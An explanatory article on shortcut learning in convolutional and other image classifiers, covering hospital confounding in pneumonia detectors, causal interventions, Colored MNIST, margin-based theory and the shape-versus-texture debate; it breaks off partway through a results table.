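# Correlation and causal structure in convolutional image classifiers

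## Image classifiers, correlation and cause

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". For most of the past fifteen years, the standard image classifier has been the convolutional neural network, or CNN. Developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled instead of writing the classification rule themselves. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The procedure uses any property of the pictures that predicts the label, including properties that have nothing to do with why the label is right. Such a classifier can score well on its developers' own data and fail on pictures from elsewhere. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how far ideas from the study of cause and effect can prevent it.

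A pneumonia detector is one of the best documented cases. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but 0.815 at Indiana.

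In the pooled data, the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried the pneumonia label and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both. Heatmaps of this second network highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image field. The heatmaps establish only that this clue was available, though *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the token as something the pneumonia detector had learned to find. The token was not necessary for identifying the hospital, since on average 36 of the 49 regions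 in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the detector used the clue. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. The gain on the familiar hospitals must come from hospital identity. The loss at Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data held only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

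The original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 also needs careful interpretation. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Within a single hospital, knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients, so much of the performance lost at Indiana probably came from recognizing the hospital rather than from reading lungs.

### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through a 3 × 3 image with the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and a 2 × 2 filter with the rows 0 1 and 2 3. At the top left the result is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the other three positions give 25, 37 and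 43. The four results form a smaller grid called a feature map. A filter with the weights 1 and −1 side by side gives zero where two side-by-side pixels are equal and a nonzero value at a vertical edge. The weights in these examples are chosen by hand, but in practice training sets them.

Each output of a filter depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the same weights apply at every position. A filter that responds to the edge of a metal token therefore does so anywhere in the image. A layer contains many filters, each with its own feature map, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to these maps. Stacking layers widens the area of the image that each value depends on. After two successive 2 × 2 filters, one value depends on nine pixels. Pooling layers, which often sit between convolutional layers, replace a neighbourhood of values with its maximum or its average, as *Transversal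 Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

Many networks then average each of the last feature maps over the whole image. This leaves one number F(k) for map k, roughly the amount of pattern k in the picture. A final linear layer computes a score for each class c, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

S(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) · F(k)

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(c′), where the sum runs over all classes c′

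For a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient has pneumonia, a similar function converts a single score into a probability. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the score S(c) is a weighted sum over positions, so one can split it into the contribution of each position. The result is an attribution map, a picture of how much each region contributed to the output. Zech and colleagues made their heatmaps this way, on the 7 × 7 grid of their network's last layer.

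This arithmetic does not mark the lungs as more relevant than the corners. There is a separate dispute about whether convolution still favours some clues over others, such as texture over shape.

### Training, and what a test set can detect

Training starts from a measure of error. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Over m training examples, with images xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the average loss of a network f is

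R(f) = (1/m) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

"Ordinary training" means choosing the f that makes this average small, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The computer does this by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times, usually on small random batches of images. The pneumonia network had about seven million weights.

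A network of that size can memorise its training images, so developers hold some back for testing. Zech and colleagues reserved 20% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients. Testing on these patients exposes memorisation but not reliance on the hospital, because they come from the same two hospitals as the training patients, and the hospital predicts pneumonia equally well in both groups. The mathematical guarantees linking training error to future error are limited in the same way. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, these guarantees assume that future examples come from the same probability distribution as the training examples.

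Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the point with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. Shape, the number of white pixels and location could each be used to classify these images, and no test set with the same layout can distinguish the three rules. Their network had learned location, and it performed at chance once the objects moved. The network was fully connected, without shared filters, and they note that a convolutional network could not have relied on location in this way.

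Convolutional networks can learn to rely on incidental correlations in their training images. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) trained five CNNs to tell apart shampoo bottles from two manufacturers. In one training set, every picture of the first manufacturer's bottles was taken with an iPhone or Samsung phone, and every picture of the second's with a Huawei or Redmi phone. Networks trained on this set scored between 50.5% and 57.3% on a test set in which phone and manufacturer were unrelated, where guessing gives 50%. ResNet34 scored 50.5%, compared with 97.4% when its training pictures had no link between phone and manufacturer.

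Outside such controlled settings, researchers usually test a classifier on data from a new place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that a network misclassified 19% of wildlife photographs from familiar camera sites and 41% from new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error still rose from 8% at familiar sites to 20% at new ones, so the wider scene cannot account for the whole gap. The often-repeated example of a classifier missing a cow on a beach comes from the same paper, as an illustration made with a commercial tagging service. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, detectors lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

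### Observing and intervening

A drop in a classifier's performance at a new hospital shows that there is a problem but doesn't explain it. To explain it, researchers use a distinction from the study of causation between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value.

The hospital (H) influences whether an X-ray image shows a metal token (M), because hospitals place tokens differently. It also influences pneumonia (Y), because hospitals admit different patients. The token has no effect on pneumonia. The causal graph is M ← H → Y. In a hypothetical dataset, hospitals A and B each supply 500 X-rays. At A, 30% of patients have pneumonia and 90% of images show a token; at B, the figures are 2% and 10%. Within each hospital, tokens are equally common in images of patients with and without pneumonia.

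| | Token visible | No token |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 135 of 450 have pneumonia | 15 of 50 |
| Hospital B | 1 of 50 | 9 of 450 |
| Both | 136 of 500 (27.2%) | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |

The observed probability of pneumonia is P(Y | M = 1) = 27.2% with a token and P(Y | M = 0) = 4.8% without one. A classifier that uses the token will do well on this data. Suppose instead that technicians put a token on all 1,000 patients. The number with pneumonia stays at 160, so P(Y | do(M = 1)) = 16%. If they remove every token, P(Y | do(M = 0)) is 16% as well. The "do" marks an intervention. In general, summing over hospitals h,

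P(Y | M = m) = Σₕ P(h | m) · P(Y | m, h)

P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σₕ P(h) · P(Y | m, h).

The two formulas differ only in the first factor. Observing a token is evidence about the hospital. 90% of images with tokens come from A, so the result is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%. Placing a token gives no evidence about the hospital, so the weights stay at one half each. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the barometer on an espresso machine, which predicts the pressure in the boiler, although forcing its reading to zero does not change that pressure.

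The 27.2% figure is correct, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that such correlations remain useful for prediction as long as nothing disturbs the system. But at a third hospital that puts tokens on every patient and where 2% of patients have pneumonia, a classifier that relies on the token alone will still estimate the risk at 27.2%.

### Terms

A structural causal model is such a graph with a rule for producing each variable from its causes and random noise U. Here the rules are H := f(U₁), M := g(H, U₂) and Y := k(H, U₃). An intervention on the token replaces the second rule with M := 1 and leaves the other two unchanged.

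The hospital in this model is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. Many vision papers call the token itself a confounder. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, found that authors use all three terms in that title informally for the same problem. It helps to distinguish them. A spurious correlation is an association between an image property and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear more often on water, while others arise from data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when that correlation changes.

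An image feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same across settings, such as hospitals or cameras. It is causal if changing it alone changes the correct label. A feature can be stable without being causal. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. The tube may be a stable feature, but it is not causal, because removing it from the picture would not make the lung healthy. A detector that relies on tubes might work in every hospital that treats the condition this way and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient in the emergency department.

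"Causal feature" is a contested working term. If the label means the patient's illness, no edit to the image can change it. Painting a white patch onto an X-ray, for example, does not give the patient pneumonia. The definition therefore makes sense only if the correct label is the one a competent reader would give the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates "causal" prediction, where the image gives rise to the label, from "anticausal" prediction, where the label gives rise to the image.

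The meaning of "spurious" is no more settled. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, first examined 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Across the literature, researchers judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, by whether it generalises to new data, by whether a person would use it, or by whether it does social or ethical harm. These tests can give different results. For example, the correlation between chest tubes and collapsed lungs could generalise well across hospitals even if the tube is irrelevant to whether a lung has collapsed.

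### Classifiers that are not convolutional

Many image classifiers are now transformers or vision-language models. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes, from the image itself, how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, however far apart they are. A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model and can answer questions in words. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists both kinds among recent models for chest X-rays. A finding about CNNs can be expected to carry over to these models only if it concerns training in general rather than convolution.

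Hospital signatures persist in recent models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that ten large models for tissue images all strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. Only one represented biological features more strongly than the centre, and only slightly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted from nine of the ten with 93–99% accuracy. The errors in cancer type traced back to images of other classes from the same centre, which is evidence that the signature affected predictions. Vision-language models can also give the same answer after a lesion is erased from the image, according to *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026).

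Other evidence about the newer models is weaker than it first appears. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer's 144 attention heads, which compute the weights between image patches. One head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched off that head in a transformer trained for diagnosis, 5% of the predictions changed, and images on which the head had concentrated on the corner were no more affected than the rest. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text.

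## The view that the training objective rewards any predictive signal

One explanation of shortcuts has four steps and applies to any classifier that learns by lowering an average loss, convolutional or not.

1. The loss compares the network's output with the label, and the image affects it only through that output.
2. Any image property that carries further information about the label can make the outputs more accurate and so lower the loss.
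3. Nothing in the loss records why a property goes with a label. A metal token and a cloudy patch of lung count equally if they predict equally well.
4. The classifier with the lowest average loss therefore uses shortcuts wherever they help.

For cross-entropy, the claim about further information has an exact form. Suppose a classifier already uses some image properties S. The lowest average loss it can reach is the conditional entropy H(Y | S), which measures how uncertain the label Y remains given S. If the classifier can also use a property M, this minimum falls by

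H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, M) = I(Y; M | S),

the information that M adds. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when M says nothing about the label beyond what S already does.

On the 1,000 hypothetical X-rays from the previous section, a classifier that ignores the image and assigns every patient the average risk of 16% has a loss of 0.440. One that uses only the token, and predicts 27.2% when it is present and 4.8% when it is absent, has a loss of 0.389. At the third hospital, where every patient has a token and 2% have pneumonia, the token classifier has a loss of 0.337, compared with 0.208 for the classifier that ignores the image.

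Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to discriminative learning, in which the network learns only to tell the classes apart. Any feature that separates cows from camels is good enough, and the network needs no model of what a cow looks like. They also doubt that larger datasets will solve the problem, because systematic biases persist even in very large ones.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset for which one can calculate the best classifier by hand. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other. They then flipped each image's label with probability 25%, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment,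 90% in a second and 10% in the test environment.

If the two training environments are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. Sometimes shape points to one label and colour to the other. Given such a conflict, and with both labels equally common, the probability that colour is right is

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) = 65%.

The best classifier for the pooled data therefore follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict. Shape affects only its confidence, which is 94% when the two agree and 65% when they don't. The table gives the calculated accuracy and cross-entropy loss of the best classifier for each choice of features.

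| Features used | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Colour | 85% | 10% | 0.423 | 1.724 |
| Both | 85% | 10% | 0.354 | 1.381 |

Arjovsky and colleagues' ordinarily trained network was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% at test. The training figure is above the calculated 85%, probably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. The test figure is above 10%, so the network didn't classify every image by colour. Ordinary training on greyscale versions of the same images gave 73.0% at test. These networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, but the calculation holds for any architecture.

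In the training data, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agreed 75% of the time in both. This difference hinted that colour was unreliable, but pooling the images discards the hint. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to make use of it.

### When a stable feature predicts the label perfectly

Colour can lower the loss in Colored MNIST because shape leaves a quarter of the labels unexplained. In many other vision tasks, the object's appearance more or less determines the label, as when a person labels each photograph by looking at the bird in it. H(Y | S) is then close to zero, and a shortcut can barely reduce it. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined conversation between two students, who conclude that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding in such cases.

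Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that ordinary training can fail even when one feature fully determines the label. One of their tests was Waterbirds, a benchmark that pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird alone determines the label, but after ordinary training the classifier was 70.8% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst (the worst-group accuracy).

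To find out why, they studied a much simpler problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of 300 numbers,

x = (B·z, y, δ).

The first number in each input is the shortcut z multiplied by B = 10, which makes it large. The shortcut equals the label y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test. The second number is y itself, and the remaining 298 numbers, δ, are random noise. A linear classifier f(x) = w·x was trained on 1,000 examples. It could have classified every example correctly, in training and at test, by putting all its weight on the second number. But even after 50,000 passes through the data, it was right on 100% of the training examples and fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

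The explanation depends on the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). It keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, the proportions between its weights approach those of the max-margin classifier. That classifier has the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that still give every training example a margin of at least 1.

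The shortcut needs only small weights. Because z is multiplied by ten, a weight of 0.1 on it gives a margin of 1 to the roughly 900 examples where the shortcut is right. The stable feature needs a weight of 1 to do the same. The shortcut gets about 100 examples wrong, but the classifier can use the noise to correct these exceptions. Suppose each noise weight is proportional to the sum of y·δ over the exceptions. An exception's own noise is part of that sum, so its margin rises in proportion to the number of noise coordinates. The margins of the other examples shift at random, by an amount that grows only with the square root of that number. With enough noise coordinates, the classifier can memorise the exceptions and still classify the rest correctly.

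Puli and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions and d the length of the input. For large enough n, if

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with high probability the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Its accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%, because the memorised noise doesn't help there. The theorem states that suitable constants C₁ and C₂ exist. With 300 inputs and about 100 exceptions, their simulation satisfies the condition on d only if C₁ is below about 0.37, so it is better read as separate evidence than as an instance of the theorem. Neither result requires a model with more weights than examples, which other researchers had suspected as a cause of shortcuts.

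Their remedy follows from a second theorem. A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. When there are more examples than weights, the reverse is also true in this problem: the only linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples is the one that uses the stable feature alone. Equal margins amount to n equations in d unknowns, and the stable feature already solves them. Puli and colleagues therefore designed "margin control" losses, which fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it. One of them, which they took from earlier work, adds a penalty on large outputs:

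log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + λ·f(x)².

On Waterbirds, the four losses they tried raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages of only two runs, and the standard deviation of the CelebA baseline was 9.4 points. With the best of the new losses, the models still misclassified about a fifth of the worst group.

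Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replied that large margins cannot be the only major cause. They analysed linear networks that minimise squared error, a loss that penalises outputs for overshooting the label and so gives no incentive to enlarge margins indefinitely. Their data fall into clusters, and most examples lie in clusters that share the shortcut. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the trained network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

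πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μₖ‖ the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take centres at distance 1. If σ² is 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Large clusters therefore dominate when the data are scattered, and Lim and colleagues found that this can persist under the penalty on large outputs. The two analyses are compatible. The guarantee from Puli and colleagues requires a feature that makes all margins exactly equal, which scattered data will usually not contain.

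### Planted shortcuts in convolutional networks

Linear classifiers allow proofs but differ greatly from CNNs. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested standard CNNs by adding a shortcut to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They enlarged each picture to 224 × 224 pixels and changed one of its 50,176 pixels. The changed pixel's position and colour varied slightly around values specific to the category. They then trained two networks on these pictures, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

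Both networks were almost perfect on test pictures with the pixel for their category. When the pixel belonged to another category, accuracy was at or below the 10% expected from guessing. Without any pixel, it was near 10% for VGG-16 and somewhat higher for ResNet-101. VGG-16 reaches about 90% on unaltered pictures, so the pixel was a better predictor than anything else the network could find in the image. This is the result we would expect if the loss rewards any predictive signal.

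Further experiments with VGG-16 showed how completely the pixel could displace other features:

- The network first learned the unaltered pictures, to about 90% accuracy, and then trained on pictures with the pixel. Afterwards it scored 0% when the pixel was swapped and close to chance when it was absent. Nothing in the loss preserves an ability that the current training images don't require.
- When only three of the ten categories had the pixel, the network recognised the other seven from their normal appearance with nearly 90% accuracy. It still failed on the three when the pixel was missing.
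- When the pixel appeared in 90% of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without it was around 70%. The remaining 10% of pictures did give the network a reason to learn other features, but it learned them less well than it would have from a full set.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that should favour more general solutions, made the last of these results worse.

In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) used shortcuts whose difficulty they could control. A cellular automaton is a rule that computes each cell in a row from nearby cells in the row above. Applying the rule repeatedly to a random first row fills an image with a pattern. Three CNNs had to distinguish such images from copies with shuffled pixels. Lei and colleagues measured difficulty as S = (1 + k)·ln n, where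 k is the number of neighbours the rule takes into account and n is the number of possible cell states. The networks learned simple rules easily and began to fail as S approached 10.

They then joined two patterns side by side, one easier than the other, either of which was enough to classify the image. Accuracy mostly followed what the easier pattern alone would allow, even when that pattern filled only a fifth of the image. Lei and colleagues conclude that training inevitably leads networks to the simplest strongly predictive pattern. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because the harder rule in every pair had an S of at least 9.89, close to or beyond the point where the networks fail to learn a rule on its own. It therefore reveals little about which pattern a network would use if it could learn both equally well. When the two were of similar difficulty, accuracy was lower than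 for the easier one alone. The pixel experiments are better evidence that one pattern can displace another, since those networks could demonstrably classify the unaltered pictures.

### Which features a network learns first

"Simplicity bias" is the tendency of neural networks to learn easily extracted properties before harder ones. *Position* (2026) summarises work showing that networks first learn differences between the average images of each class, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later more complicated statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks just learn whatever is most frequent in the data, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple.

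*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. It finds that networks can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports an example from tasks that depend on texture. The networks learned from a few low-frequency components of the image, which capture gradual changes in brightness, although the many high-frequency components, which capture fine detail, predicted the label better. The loss alone cannot explain this result, because using the better predictor would have lowered it further.

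Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. Some of the theory has this limitation. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the shortcut faster under certain conditions, but the proof covers only the initial stages of training.

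LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary gradient descent on small batches. In their data, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network must combine them. A third input, x₃, is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of cases.

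At first, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the true rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut's initial push is larger by a factor of about √d for inputs of length d. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(margin)), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin, those examples hardly affect the weights, and the network almost stops learning the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is small enough, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions as d grows. This happens even with enough data for the network to have learned the true rule if there had been no shortcut.

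The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In simulations with larger fixed values of λ, the exceptions continued to influence the network, which eventually learned the true rule, though some of its neurons still encoded the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only an idealised calculation for that case.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives further evidence that early learning hinders later learning. Its method trains a network, finds the directions in which the weights are largest, and then trains again while blocking updates along those directions. In a test with extreme simplicity bias, this was enough for the network to learn the more complex feature.

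### An objective indifferent to causes

The loss rewards any predictive signal, which explains why ordinary training doesn't exclude shortcuts but doesn't imply that training works against causal features. Malhotra and colleagues expect that their CNNs would have relied on shape if it had been the most informative feature, as it was in the greyscale version of Colored MNIST.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured how much shortcut learning depends on the training data. They trained the CNN ResNet18 on versions of Waterbirds with the same number of training images but different shares of exceptions (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land).

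| Exceptions in each class | Accuracy, landbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

With no exceptions in training, bird and background predict the label equally well, and the loss doesn't favor either. A network that relied only on the background would score 0% on both groups. ResNet18 scored 34% and 22%, so it had also learned something about the birds. Its pretraining on ImageNet may have helped. Le and colleagues also tested two vision transformers on the standard version of the benchmark. Their worst-group accuracies were 65% and 66%, within the range of 46% to 70% for three CNNs, which is consistent with the problem not being specific to convolution.

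Changing the optimiser's settings can also change which features a classifier relies on, even when the loss stays the same. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that taking larger steps in gradient descent reduced reliance on shortcuts across a range of datasets and architectures. They attribute this to the network assigning high confidence to its wrong answers on examples where the shortcut fails, which gives those errors a strong effect on the weights. Puli and colleagues had noticed that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the step size and the weight decay. They attributed this to large values of both making training unstable, which keeps margins from growing.

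Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use by treating learning as data compression. On this account, the network should favour the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and those that correct its errors on the training images. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 500 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves 0.1 bits per image in corrections. The colour rule then has the lower total below 5,000 training images, and the shape rule has the lower total above that.

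They tested this on a variant of Colored MNIST. When shape was the better predictor and colour the simpler one, networks relied on colour in small datasets and on shape in larger ones. In a second version, each image also had a small watermark from a set of patterns specific to its environment. The watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network needed many examples to learn them. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks with still more data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the features in this dataset are much easier to separate than they would be in photographs.

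## The view that convolution is to blame

When several signals would each be enough to classify an image, a loss that rewards all of them doesn't determine which one a network will use. Some researchers argue that convolution biases networks towards texture (patterns that repeat across a surface, such as fur or brickwork) and away from shape (the arrangement of an object's contours).

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, gives two reasons. The first is that each filter covers a small neighbourhood, which can contain the stripes in a patch of fur but not the relation between a cat's ears and its tail. The second is that pooling discards spatial relations. The four feature-map values in the earlier worked example (19, 25, 37 and 43) average 31 in any arrangement, so a network that averages its last feature maps loses the location of each pattern.

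This makes global shape harder to use, but not impossible. In a deep network, each value in the last feature maps can depend on a large part of the image, so a filter there could respond to a whole outline before any averaging.

A network may also have little need for global shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports results for BagNets, versions of the CNN ResNet-50 in which each value depends only on a small square of the image. The correct label was among the five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with a BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixels and 86.4% with one limited to 33 × 33 pixels, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted network. Local evidence is thus enough for most of ImageNet, which reflects the photographs and their labels as much as convolution.

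### Shape and texture in conflict

The same work by Geirhos and colleagues made the preference for texture widely known. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three CNNs.

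Their next experiment counts against a purely architectural explanation. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, the same ResNet-50 architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. The 9 × 9 BagNet scored only 10.0% on the repainted images, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50, so the task required larger-scale structure, which a convolutional network could learn.

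Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of the bias in ordinary training. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn, using pictures of a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). Shape and texture therefore came from the same alphabet and differed only in scale. The two CNNs they trained learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

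The way training photographs are cropped affects how much a network relies on shape. Developers usually train on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a picture. A crop that small often cuts off an animal's outline but keeps its fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's share of shape choices on cue-conflict images rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a further series of networks, they combined larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, and the share reached 62.2%.

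The share rose both because the network recognised more shapes and because it recognised fewer textures. Correct shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images, and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. The network's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on sketches.

Hermann and colleagues also tested convolution directly, by replacing every convolutional layer in ResNet-50 with attention. The share of shape choices was 20.2%, against 23.2% for the convolutional version. This suggests that shared filters are not the cause. Locality still could be, because each attention layer also covered only a small neighbourhood.

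One of their results supports the complaint about pooling. A linear classifier could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image from ResNet-50's last feature maps with 66.2% accuracy, but it was less accurate after the averaging step. Pooling therefore removed some of the shape information that had reached the end of the network.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

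- The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour, so a network that follows it may not be following texture.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence over all positions therefore receives more texture than shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons of the categories, which were silhouettes and may have steered them towards shape.

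They also objected that a test with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on each cue in an ordinary photograph. To measure dependence, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

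| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
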